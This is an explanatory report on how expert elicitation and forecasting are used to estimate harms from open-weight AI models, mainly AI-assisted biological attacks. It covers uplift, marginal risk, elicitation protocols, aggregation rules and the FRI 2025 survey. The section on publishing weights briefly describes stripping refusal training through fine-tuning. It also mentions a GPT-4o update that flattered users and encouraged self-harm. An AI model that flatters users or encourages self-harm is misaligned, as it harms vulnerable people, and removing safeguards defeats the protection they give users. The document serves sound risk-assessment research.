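# Expert elicitation and forecasting as evidence about harms from open-weight AI models

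## Open-weight models and why their harms are estimated by judgment

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers and governments have to decide which models should be released this way, based partly on harms that have not happened. The most discussed is a biological attack carried out with a model's help. Researchers cannot stage such an attack to measure the risk, so they ask biosecurity specialists and people with strong records in forecasting contests how likely such harms are and how much a given model or policy would change the odds.

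A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it acquires in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes a range of access, from models that a company keeps to itself, through chatbots and programming interfaces and then downloadable weights, to releases that also include the training code and data. Only the last kind is strictly open source, although people often use the term for any downloadable model.

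### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

A company that offers a model as a service runs it on computers it controls and can see incoming requests. It can filter inputs and outputs, close an account or withdraw the model. A company that publishes the weights gives up all of these powers.

Filters outside the model are the easiest safeguard to remove, because a user who runs the model at home can leave them out. Training that makes a model refuse harmful requests is part of the weights and takes a little more effort to strip. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of new examples. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which ten unrelated examples were enough to defeat leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. One skilled team can strip the safeguards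 once and post the altered model for everyone else. Keeping hazardous text out of the training data holds up better, though a user can still give the model the missing information later.

The developer also loses the ability to monitor use, since the model runs on users' own machines or rented ones, and by default the developer sees none of it. The third loss is the ability to recall a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not recall gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because that was an open-weight model that users were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Hosting sites can delete a file, which stops many casual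 users, but existing copies keep circulating. The NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, gave the example of a model that Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central point of control.

Open and closed models differ less than this suggests. Users also get around the safeguards of hosted models with cleverly worded prompts, and sometimes by fine-tuning through the company's own interface. The largest open models take serious computing power and expertise to run and modify, so Tse and colleagues attribute most of the misuse risk at the frontier to well-resourced actors. Open weights also have real benefits, since they let outside researchers inspect the model, hospitals keep patient data on site, and small language communities adapt the model to their needs. But a developer can publish withheld weights later and cannot recall published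 ones, so any estimate of harm it relies on must be made before release.

### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is the increase in a person's success at a task that comes from using an AI model. Measuring it requires a comparison group, which the first studies lacked. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2024) describes a 2023 exercise in which small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to gather information relevant to an attack. The paper reporting the exercise concluded that such models would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but no group worked with the internet alone, so the exercise could not show what the chatbots had added. Researchers at RAND then randomly assigned 45 participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus a model, and OpenAI ran a similar comparison with 100 participants. Neither study found a statistically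 significant difference. Newer models have long since surpassed the ones tested, but the use of a comparison group remains valuable.

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what closed models, other open models and ordinary tools already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for assessing it. An analyst identifies the threat and the attacker, then describes the existing risk and defences, before looking for evidence that open models add to the risk. The analyst then considers how easily new defences could counter any added risk and states the assumptions made. The paper checks seven published misuse studies against these steps and finds six incomplete.

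An example with invented numbers shows how uplift differs from marginal risk. Suppose 10 people in 100 complete a hard technical task with the internet alone, and 15 in 100 complete it with a model. The uplift is 5 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. Suppose also that the chance of some harm in a given year is 0.30% now and would be 0.36% if a developer published a certain model. The marginal risk is 0.06 percentage points, or six chances in 10,000 per year. Calculating the marginal risk from the uplift would require further assumptions about who would try the task and what would follow.

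Marginal risk also depends on what is already available. If a rival had published a comparable model the month before and raised the chance to 0.35%, the same release would add only 0.01 points. Under the NTIA's definition, a risk counts as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from closed models, from other technologies and from open models already in circulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the problem that small marginal risks can accumulate. Thirty releases that each seemed negligible at the time, adding 0.01 points apiece, would together double the original 0.30%.

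### From a test score to a harm

Several steps lie between a model's score on a biology test and an epidemic. The model has to supply something useful, a person has to be able to act on it, somebody has to want to do harm and make an attempt, the attempt has to succeed, and the consequences have to be large. A simple expression holds most of this:

expected harmful events per year = N × a × s × h

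Here N is the number of people capable of an attempt, a is the chance that any one of them makes one in a given year, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the chance that a success causes harm above a stated size. A model could raise N and s. If a trial showed that a model doubles s, the expected number of events would double only if the other three terms stayed the same, and the number itself would remain unknown until someone supplied values for those terms.

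| Link in the chain | Source of evidence | Can researchers measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and probing by specialists | Yes, for models that exist |
| What a person can do with it | Controlled trials with volunteers | Partly, on harmless stand-in tasks |
| Whether anyone attempts an attack | A handful of past cases | No |
| Whether an attempt succeeds | The same few cases | Barely |
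| How much harm follows | Past epidemics and disease modelling | Indirectly |

The first link has the most data. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before its release, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical biology knowledge (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). The top models on that test, open and closed, came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. With scores this high, many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, and recent gains are concentrated in the hard ones (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*). SecureBio, which builds such benchmarks, says in its *2025 in Review* that how scores translate into real-world risk is an open question. The gap between scores and risk is also the main subject of a long literature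 review introduced in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* by Turner (2026), who has spent some 15 years in and around biodefence.

Controlled trials provide evidence on the second link. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with limited biology training could perform at or above expert level on computer-based tasks with a model's help. Those tasks exclude laboratory work, which was the subject of the 2025 trial discussed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

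Even where measurement is possible, existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", as the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 (quoted in Zhang). A model may do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities because the testers did not draw out what it can do. This worry is greater with open weights, because the risk depends on the most dangerous version a capable user could make from the published file. Zhang adds that evaluators often do not state which attacker they have in mind, and a result for a lone beginner is weak evidence about what a funded team could do.

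Researchers cannot measure motivation, because no trial can recruit people who intend mass murder and those people have every reason to hide. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials needed for an attack. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of making an attempt in a given year, there would be about one attempt every 33 years on average. If the chance were one in 100,000, there would be one about every three years. Nobody has data that could distinguish between these two rates.

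History does not settle the size of the risk either. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, warn against reading the absence of catastrophic misuse of open-weight models as evidence of safety. It is evidence of safety, but weak evidence. If a kind of event had a 0.3% chance of occurring each year, there would be an 86% chance of seeing none in 50 years. At 3% a year, the chance would still be 22%. Fifty years without the event would therefore favour the lower figure by about four to one, which is far too little to rule out a risk ten times as high. For open-weight models with advanced biological skills, the record is a few years long at most.

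Finally, the model often does not exist yet. The NTIA observed in 2024 that research on released models provides a baseline but cannot measure in advance what a future release would add, and that the evidence to justify a restriction may arrive only after the weights are public. Peppin and colleagues found no studies that connected access to information with the later steps, and they asked for studies of the whole chain. Some of those steps will remain unobservable no matter how much money is spent on trials, so any estimate for the whole chain will rely partly on judgment.

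### Asking people for probabilities

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining such judgments. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan describes it as seeking carefully reasoned judgments about an uncertain quantity from people who work in the field, often as probability distributions. The method is much older than the AI debate. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (2010) calls it one of the only options when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence. Morgan insists that it is no cheap substitute for the science, and Morgan's 2014 paper, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, distinguishes topics where some people know enough to make predictions from topics where nobody does. AI-assisted attacks seem to involve both kinds of topic. A virologist knows which procedures beginners fail at, but it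 is much less clear that anyone knows how many people will attempt an attack.

Partly for that reason, many studies also recruit superforecasters, generalists chosen for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. In a tournament, many people answer the same questions, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The scores show, among other things, calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten happens. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a tournament on catastrophic risks with 170 participants, half of them superforecasters and half subject specialists. They forecast alone, revised after talking within their own group, then debated in mixed groups and revised again. The superforecasters had earned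 their records on short-term questions, where answers arrive soon enough to score, but questions about rare catastrophes offer no such feedback.

A forecast of harm can be a baseline risk, which is the probability of the harm with no added assumption about AI capabilities or policy, or a conditional forecast, which is the probability if some other stated event has happened. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic (one started by deliberate or accidental release) with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3%, and the risk if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test at 1.5%.

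A single forecaster's baseline has to equal the average of their forecasts with and without the condition, weighted by how likely they think the condition is. Someone who gives a baseline of 0.3% and a conditional forecast of 1.5% cannot consistently give the condition more than a 20% chance, because 0.2 × 1.5% is already 0.3%. Group medians can break this rule because each median may come from a different person. The gap between the two figures does not measure what the capability would cause. If models match virologists early, AI is also progressing faster in general, and forecasters may be responding to that. The gap is not the marginal risk of open weights either, because the condition concerns what a model can do, whoever holds its weights.

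The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and the interquartile range covers the middle half of them, from a quarter of the way up to three quarters. Suppose seven people give annual probabilities of 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 1%, 2% and 10%. The median is 0.3% and the interquartile range is 0.1% to 2%. The ordinary average is 1.95%, more than six times the median, almost entirely because of the 10% answer. A wide interquartile range means that the forecasters disagree, but the range doesn't measure how unsure each of them is, and forecasters with a narrow range can still be wrong.

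A figure such as 0.3% or 1.5% is therefore a judgment, although it looks like a measured rate. It reflects what a particular group believed on a particular date, after reading particular materials, about a chain of events that nobody has observed from start to finish. A developer or government deciding whether a model's weights should become public needs to know whether such an estimate is evidence of the danger itself or only of informed opinion about it.

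## How expert forecasts are collected and combined

An estimate's value as evidence about harm depends partly on how the organisers produced it. They choose who answers, write the questions, decide whether respondents may talk to one another, and pick a rule for combining the answers into one figure. Some of these choices can change the result by a factor of ten or more.

### Choosing the panel

Forecasts about AI-assisted attacks ideally come from people who understand both the relevant science and what current models can do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed how to quantify such risks. Participants thought that meaningful estimates required people with both kinds of knowledge, and that such people were rare. Some suggested well-calibrated generalist forecasters as a partial substitute, but others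 doubted that a good record of forecasting world events would help anyone judge how much a model assists with one technical step of an attack. Participants also considered panels simulated by AI models. Regardless of who was on the panel, they wanted an experienced facilitator. They also noted that experts struggle to give informed answers without some initial data, such as test results or incident reports.

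There is some evidence that expertise helps. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment by Cooke and Goossens that compared teachers at a technical training institution with their students. On technical questions, the teachers' ranges were narrower and matched the true answers better. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern in earlier research, although the averaged answers of large crowds of novices can rival those of small groups of experts. All of this evidence concerns questions with known answers, whereas the number of future attacks is unknown.

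### Writing the question

"Could AI cause an epidemic?" is a poor forecasting question because two people who expect the same future could answer it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey instead specified a date and a threshold, asking about a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Such a question also needs a rule stating who will decide what happened and from which records. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about where covid-19 came from, so a question about a human-caused epidemic could stay unresolved long after the epidemic ended unless the organisers named a body to decide it.

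Questions about policies are harder to write, because a conditional forecast also reflects whatever else the condition suggests about the world. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give the example of a mask mandate during the covid-19 pandemic. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives might still predict more deaths with a mandate, because they expect one mainly when the pandemic is going badly. The paper's remedy is to ask about a policy that takes effect immediately, with everything else equal. The same wording would suit a question about open weights. If respondents imagine a developer publishing a particular model's weights tomorrow, they have less reason to infer other things from the decision, such as that the developer had found the model harmless.

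The format of the answer also affects forecasts, and the effect can be very large for small probabilities. In the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard cites a survey the institute published in 2023, in which college graduates who answered in percentages gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute asked them to answer in the form "1 in X" and showed them examples of unlikely events, such as dying from lightning. The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

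The follow-up both changed the format and added the examples, so it doesn't show which had the larger effect. Thinking in percentages may make people reluctant to go below 1%, and reading about lightning may draw them towards very small numbers. Specialists and superforecasters have more practice with small probabilities and may shift less. But even if the effect were a thousand times smaller for them, it would still change an estimate by a factor of 750.

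Experts can give different answers even when two questions differ only in their use of synonyms. Bouchard also mentions a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that polls machine-learning researchers. Respondents gave different forecasts for the automation of all tasks and of all occupations, although an occupation is a set of tasks. The difference surprised the team that ran the survey.

### The error in the LEAP report

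The answers to a precisely worded question can still be reported wrongly. This happened with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 to collect regular forecasts from more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results that November. For one question, forecasters estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid progress) as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The paper presented this expected share of the panel as a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would be the closest match.

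Bouchard noticed the mismatch, and the pseudonymous forum writer titotal set out the problem in full in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. titotal separates three quantities that the report had conflated: the expert's own probability of rapid progress, the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel that will choose it.

An expert might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and expect the panel to pick "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% probability if it isn't. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. If 90% and 20% are instead the shares of the panel that would choose "rapid" in each case, the expert's best single forecast of that share depends on the scoring rule. Under a squared-error penalty, it is the average of the two shares weighted by their probabilities,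 which is again 36%. Under an absolute-error penalty, it is 20%, the more likely of the two. The same beliefs can therefore produce an answer of 23%, 36% or 20%. Bouchard compares confusing these quantities to reading a candidate's predicted 55% share of the vote as a 55% chance of winning.

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. titotal doubts that the new wording makes the figure reliable. The question took up three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and did not end with a reminder of what respondents were supposed to estimate. If the institute confused the quantities in its own report, many respondents probably did too. One superforecaster admitted doing so, and nobody can now tell which question each person answered.

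The institute chose the odd wording so that forecasts could be scored by counting the panel's votes, since people may still disagree in 2030 about whether AI progress was "rapid". Ezra Karger of the institute also objected that the problem had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had several kinds of support. titotal accepts that point, since the criticism concerns one question out of 18, and suggests asking experts for their own probability and then for a prediction of the panel's view. This would have taken respondents a minute or two and recorded the two beliefs separately.

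### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

Another member of the LEAP team defended the question as a case of "intersubjective resolution", which uses a group's later judgment in place of a fact that no one can observe. This addresses a problem with scoring forecasts. Tournaments normally reward accuracy with a measure such as the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. If the outcome will not be known for decades, or concerns a policy that nobody adopts, the forecast cannot be scored this way, and a forecaster who guesses in ten seconds earns the same reward as one who works for a week.

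Reciprocal scoring is the best-developed method for rewarding forecasts that can't be checked against outcomes. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong records, split them into two groups that cannot communicate, and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The reward falls with the squared distance between the prediction and that median. If everyone expects the other group to study the question carefully and report honestly, the best way to predict its median is to do the same.

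Karger and colleagues express this in a short model. Let θ be the true value, f the forecast that a person submits, and m the average forecast of the others. The person loses

α(f − θ)² + π(f − m)² + the cost of effort

where α measures how much the person cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. The best forecast is a weighted average of what the person expects θ and m to be:

f = (α × expected θ + π × expected m) / (α + π)

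When a person thinks the others' errors will cancel out, θ and m have the same expected value, so the person reports an honest estimate. A larger prize then increases effort without distorting the answer.

Reciprocal scoring discourages people from reporting views they expect others to reject. Suppose a biosecurity specialist believes that the chance of some harm is 2%, but expects the other group to say 0.5%. If the specialist cares equally about the truth and the prize for matching the other group, the best forecast is 1.25%, and a larger prize moves it closer to 0.5%. This incentive is a serious drawback if specialists are consulted because they know things other people don't.

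To address this problem, the paper proposes large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. This calculation works for information the other team can look up, such as a foreign-language news article, but less well for a judgment that comes from years in a laboratory. Forecasters could also collude with a friend in the other group, or settle on an easy answer such as zero, since nobody gains by departing from the answer everyone else is giving. To counter these risks, the paper suggests including people known for hard work, requiring written reasons and keeping the teams anonymous.

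Karger and colleagues tested whether reciprocal scoring makes forecasts less accurate by asking 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities that would be known within weeks, such as covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They told one group that its prizes would depend on Brier scores, a second that its prizes would depend on how close its forecasts were to those of a superforecaster panel (reciprocal scoring), and a third that its prizes would be drawn at random. On a standardised scale where lower numbers mean smaller errors, the median was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with the random draw. A second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, slightly favoured Brier scoring. Reciprocal scoring thus gets people to try harder. But the test used ordinary quantities with plenty of public data, so it cannot show that the method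 works for rare catastrophes.

The second study in the paper is closer to that use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters predicted US covid-19 deaths, with and without 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams had no contact, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. The paper presents this as a sign that the method gives stable results. But the forecasters' median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people died in the first nine months of that year. Both teams could read the same epidemiological models and news stories, so they could agree and both be wrong. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, by 15% on average.

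Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, nonetheless recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range questions, arguing that even modest improvements in forecasts one to five years ahead could save many lives. For an open-weight release, the method seems most useful as a check on forecasters' effort, but it can't replace asking them what they themselves believe.

### Private estimates, discussion and revision

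Most procedures start with private estimates, because people who hear a confident colleague's number first tend to stay near it. Organisers may ask for a range as well as a best guess. In the covid-19 tournament, forecasters gave five percentiles for the number of deaths, from the 5th (a 5% chance that deaths would be lower) to the 95th. Murphy and colleagues found that uncertainty within individual experts' forecasts accounted for about half of the total variation in LEAP, and disagreement between experts for the other half, so a survey that collects one number per person misses the uncertainty within forecasts.

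The respondents then see one another's reasons and revise their forecasts. This can expose a misread question, a forgotten piece of evidence or an arithmetic mistake, but it takes time. The covid-19 tournament ran for two weeks, with no sharing in the first four days, and forecasters made about four forecasts per question on average. The catastrophic-risk tournament described earlier, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022, according to Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. Revision can also continue for years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how LEAP, in its eighth wave, asked panellists again about AI's impact on society by 2040, which they had first forecast in the summer of 2025.

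The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, keeps the experts anonymous. They send their estimates and reasons to a facilitator, who circulates a summary, and the experts revise their estimates over two or more rounds. Anonymity reduces the pressure on junior researchers to defer to famous ones. But people who see the group's middle estimate tend to move towards it, whether or not they have learned anything, so the answers can converge without becoming more accurate.

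The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified version of the Delphi method. Experts research the question and give a private first estimate. They then see everyone's answers and discuss them, mainly to find out whether they understood the question the same way and why their answers differ. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the organisers average these without requiring consensus. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use IDEA to estimate each step of an AI-assisted cyberattack, asking experts for a most likely value and a range around it.

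In Cooke's classical model, experts answer the real questions and also "seed" questions that test them on their own field. The organisers already know the answers to the seed questions or will soon learn them. Experts who do well on the seed questions get more weight on the real ones.

| | Delphi | IDEA | Cooke's classical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between experts | Anonymous feedback over several rounds | Open discussion between two private estimates | None required |
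| Usual final figure | Median of the last round | Equal-weight average of the second estimates | Average weighted by results on seed questions |
| Main weakness | Pressure to move towards the middle | Forceful people can sway the discussion | Most of the weight can fall on one or two people |

Organisers can mix these procedures, for example by adding seed questions to an IDEA exercise. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, 2020) compares Cooke's model with SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, in which a facilitator helps the group agree on a single distribution. A single distribution gives decision-makers one coherent answer, but it can hide disagreement they would want to know about.

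### How Cooke's weights work

For each seed question, an expert names three values: one that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into the bins about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score is

C = probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2q × Σ s ln(s/p)

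where q is the number of seed questions, p is the expected share of answers in a bin, s is the actual share, and the sum runs over the four bins. In words, C is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

With 20 seed questions, an expert scores 1 if the true answers split 1, 9, 9 and 1 across the expert's four bins, and about 0.27 if they split 2, 8, 7 and 3. An overconfident expert, whose ranges are so narrow that 12 of the 20 true answers fall outside them (a split of 6, 4, 4 and 6), scores about 0.0000014.

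The information score rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could otherwise look calibrated by giving very wide ones:

I = average over questions of Σ p ln(p/r)

Here r is the share of the whole plausible range that lies in a bin, so the score rises as the expert squeezes more probability into less space. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, divided by the total for all the experts:

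w = (C × I) / Σ (C × I)

An expert whose calibration score falls below a chosen cut-off gets no weight. The weights of the remaining experts depend almost entirely on calibration, because calibration scores can differ by a factor of 100,000, as the example shows, while information scores seldom differ by more than a factor of a few. A small difference in luck can therefore determine whose forecasts affect the combined result.

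*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated panels of eight experts who answered 20 seed questions. When the organisers chose the cut-off to get the best combined score, the weights were so uneven that the panel behaved as if it had between 1.2 and 1.5 members. The paper also examines seed questions that share a common cause, such as several about the same flu season. One surprise can make a good expert miss many of these questions, but the score counts each miss as separate evidence of poor calibration. With moderate dependence, 25.5% of well-calibrated generalists scored below 0.05, compared with about 5% under a sound test. A corrected score reduced this to about 9%.

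Researchers have long argued over whether performance weights beat equal weights. Early tests favoured performance weights, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* notes that these tests judged the weights on the same seed questions used to set them. The tests also measured success by calibration times information, the same product used to calculate the weights. Cross-validation addresses the first objection by setting the weights on some of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. Colson and Cooke did this in 2017 with 33 studies. Performance weights won in 32 studies when the same questions were used to set and test them, and in 26 when they were tested on fresh questions. On fresh questions, the equal-weight forecasts were better calibrated, so the advantage of performance weights came from their narrower ranges.

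That result still uses the product of the two scores to measure success. In the wider literature, McAndrew and colleagues found that more advanced methods gave only marginal gains over equal weights, with no agreement on which method is best. Performance weighting seems worth trying when good seed questions exist, but few exist for AI-assisted attacks. A researcher can write 20 questions about infection rates or laboratory accidents, but it is unclear whether skill at answering them carries over to estimating how many people will attempt mass murder.

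### Turning many answers into one

When there are no seed questions, or the organisers distrust them, they have to choose a simpler rule. For n experts with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the usual options are:

- median = the middle value after sorting, or the average of the two middle values if n is even
- mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n
- geometric mean of odds: convert each probability to odds, o = p / (1 − p), calculate O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and convert back with p = O / (1 + O)

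Suppose five experts put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3%. The odds are about 0.00005, 0.001, 0.003, 0.0101 and 0.111, and the fifth root of their product is 0.0028, so the geometric mean of odds gives 0.28%. The mean is about 2.3%, nearly eight times the median of the same five answers. The next table shows how the results change if one expert gives a more extreme answer.

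| Rule | Original answers | Lowest answer falls to 0.00005% | Highest answer rises to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.28% | 0.11% | 0.43% |
| Mean | 2.3% | 2.3% | 10.3% |

The median does not depend on how extreme the outer answers are. This guards against typing errors and misread questions, but it also discards the views of a well-informed minority. The 10% answer accounts for 88% of the mean. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both very low and very high answers, because it averages ratios. An expert who says 0.1% instead of 1% moves it about as much as one who says 0.01% instead of 0.1%.

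A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers are. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the 2022 tournament, found that 13 of 161 predictions were no higher than about one in 8 trillion. Some forecasters, most of them superforecasters, had entered exactly zero. The analysis excluded the zeros on the grounds that nobody can be infinitely sure. Those forecasters presumably meant that the risk was tiny, so excluding their answers raises the combined estimate.

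Each rule suits a different belief about why experts disagree. If one of the five is right and there's no way to tell which, each has a one-in-five chance of being right, so the combined probability is the mean. If all five are making noisy estimates of the same quantity, and their errors are multiplicative, as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean of odds makes better use of the answers. If some of the answers are probably mistakes, the median is safest. McAndrew and colleagues note that when experts with different information are each well calibrated, the average of their distributions is too spread out to be well calibrated.

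The choice can greatly change the expected death toll. If the epidemic would kill 100,000 people, the expected toll is 300 deaths a year with the median, about 280 with the geometric mean of odds and about 2,280 with the mean. Suppose a safeguard would halve the risk at a cost of $5 billion a year, and a government will pay up to $10 million to prevent a death. With the median, the safeguard prevents 150 expected deaths a year, worth $1.5 billion, so the government should reject it. With the mean, it prevents about 1,140, worth $11.4 billion, so the government should adopt it. The size of the epidemic is also uncertain, and a few very large possible epidemics could dominate the expected toll just as the 10% answer dominates the mean.

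For a decision about harm, the mean is better in principle, because expected harm rises in proportion to probability and a decision-maker cannot dismiss a high estimate just because it is unusual. In this example, though, the mean depends almost entirely on one expert's estimate. It would help to find out why that expert said 10%, since they might have seen an argument that the other four missed, or might have been thinking of the whole century instead of one year.

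Estimates of how much a safeguard would reduce risk are more robust than estimates of the risk itself. If all five experts think the safeguard would halve the risk, the combined estimate falls by almost exactly half under each of the three rules. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about risk models, which can disagree widely about annual damage and still rank interventions in the same order. Relative estimates can therefore help a government choose between safeguards, but deciding whether a model's risk is below a fixed limit requires an absolute estimate.

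## The 2025 survey of biosecurity experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey produced the estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% for a human-caused epidemic. The institute described it as the largest study up to then of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey, and an institute memo of the same title summarises the results. Forty-six experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again under various assumptions about what AI models could do and which safeguards were in place.

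### Who answered

The institute looked for experts among faculty at top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, attendees of major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at think tanks that work on biosecurity. It invited superforecasters who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. TIME magazine, which had early access to the results, reported that participants answered between December 2024 and February 2025.

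Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity only and 8 in laboratory biology only. Most (78%) had a doctorate. The most common fields of study were a branch of biology (46%) and medicine (26%).

The experts know a lot about whether someone could act on a model's advice in a laboratory. They may know less about how many people would try to cause an epidemic, since none of the four recruiting sources is an obvious place to find terrorism specialists. They were also not a random sample of biologists. Someone who attends a workshop on AI and biosecurity has probably already decided that the danger deserves attention, which could push the estimates up. However, the superforecasters had no such reason to be on the panel and gave similar results, so concern about the subject probably doesn't fully explain the experts' figures.

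### The estimates and the spread behind them

The survey included thirteen scenarios about AI capabilities. In one, respondents had to suppose that an AI model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a benchmark of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Other scenarios concerned long-form questions about biological risk and the share of non-experts whom AI would enable to synthesise influenza virus.

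| Assumption | Median expert's chance of the epidemic in 2028 | Equivalent rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | Once in 333 years |
| AI matches the top team on the VCT | 1.5% | Once in 67 years |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% | Once in 80 years |
| The same, with AI safeguards and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | Once in 250 years |

If the annual chance stayed the same for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% using the baseline and about 14% using the VCT figure. The respondents forecast only 2028, so this calculation just shows how large the difference is.

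Several other capabilities also raised the median to about 1.5%. These increases can't be added together, because the scenarios overlap. A model that matches top virologists on one test will probably do well on others, so a respondent who raised their risk estimate by 1.2 percentage points for each of two scenarios wouldn't necessarily expect a rise of 2.4 points if both came true.

The median for the influenza scenario was 1.25%, which is a little surprising because it is slightly lower than the 1.5% for the question-and-answer test. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living virus, that would be much more direct evidence of danger than a high test score. With 46 respondents, the gap could easily be noise. Even so, the answers do not seem to rise steadily with how much practical help each scenario describes. Some respondents may have treated every scenario as a sign that AI had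 become very capable, and given roughly the same number each time.

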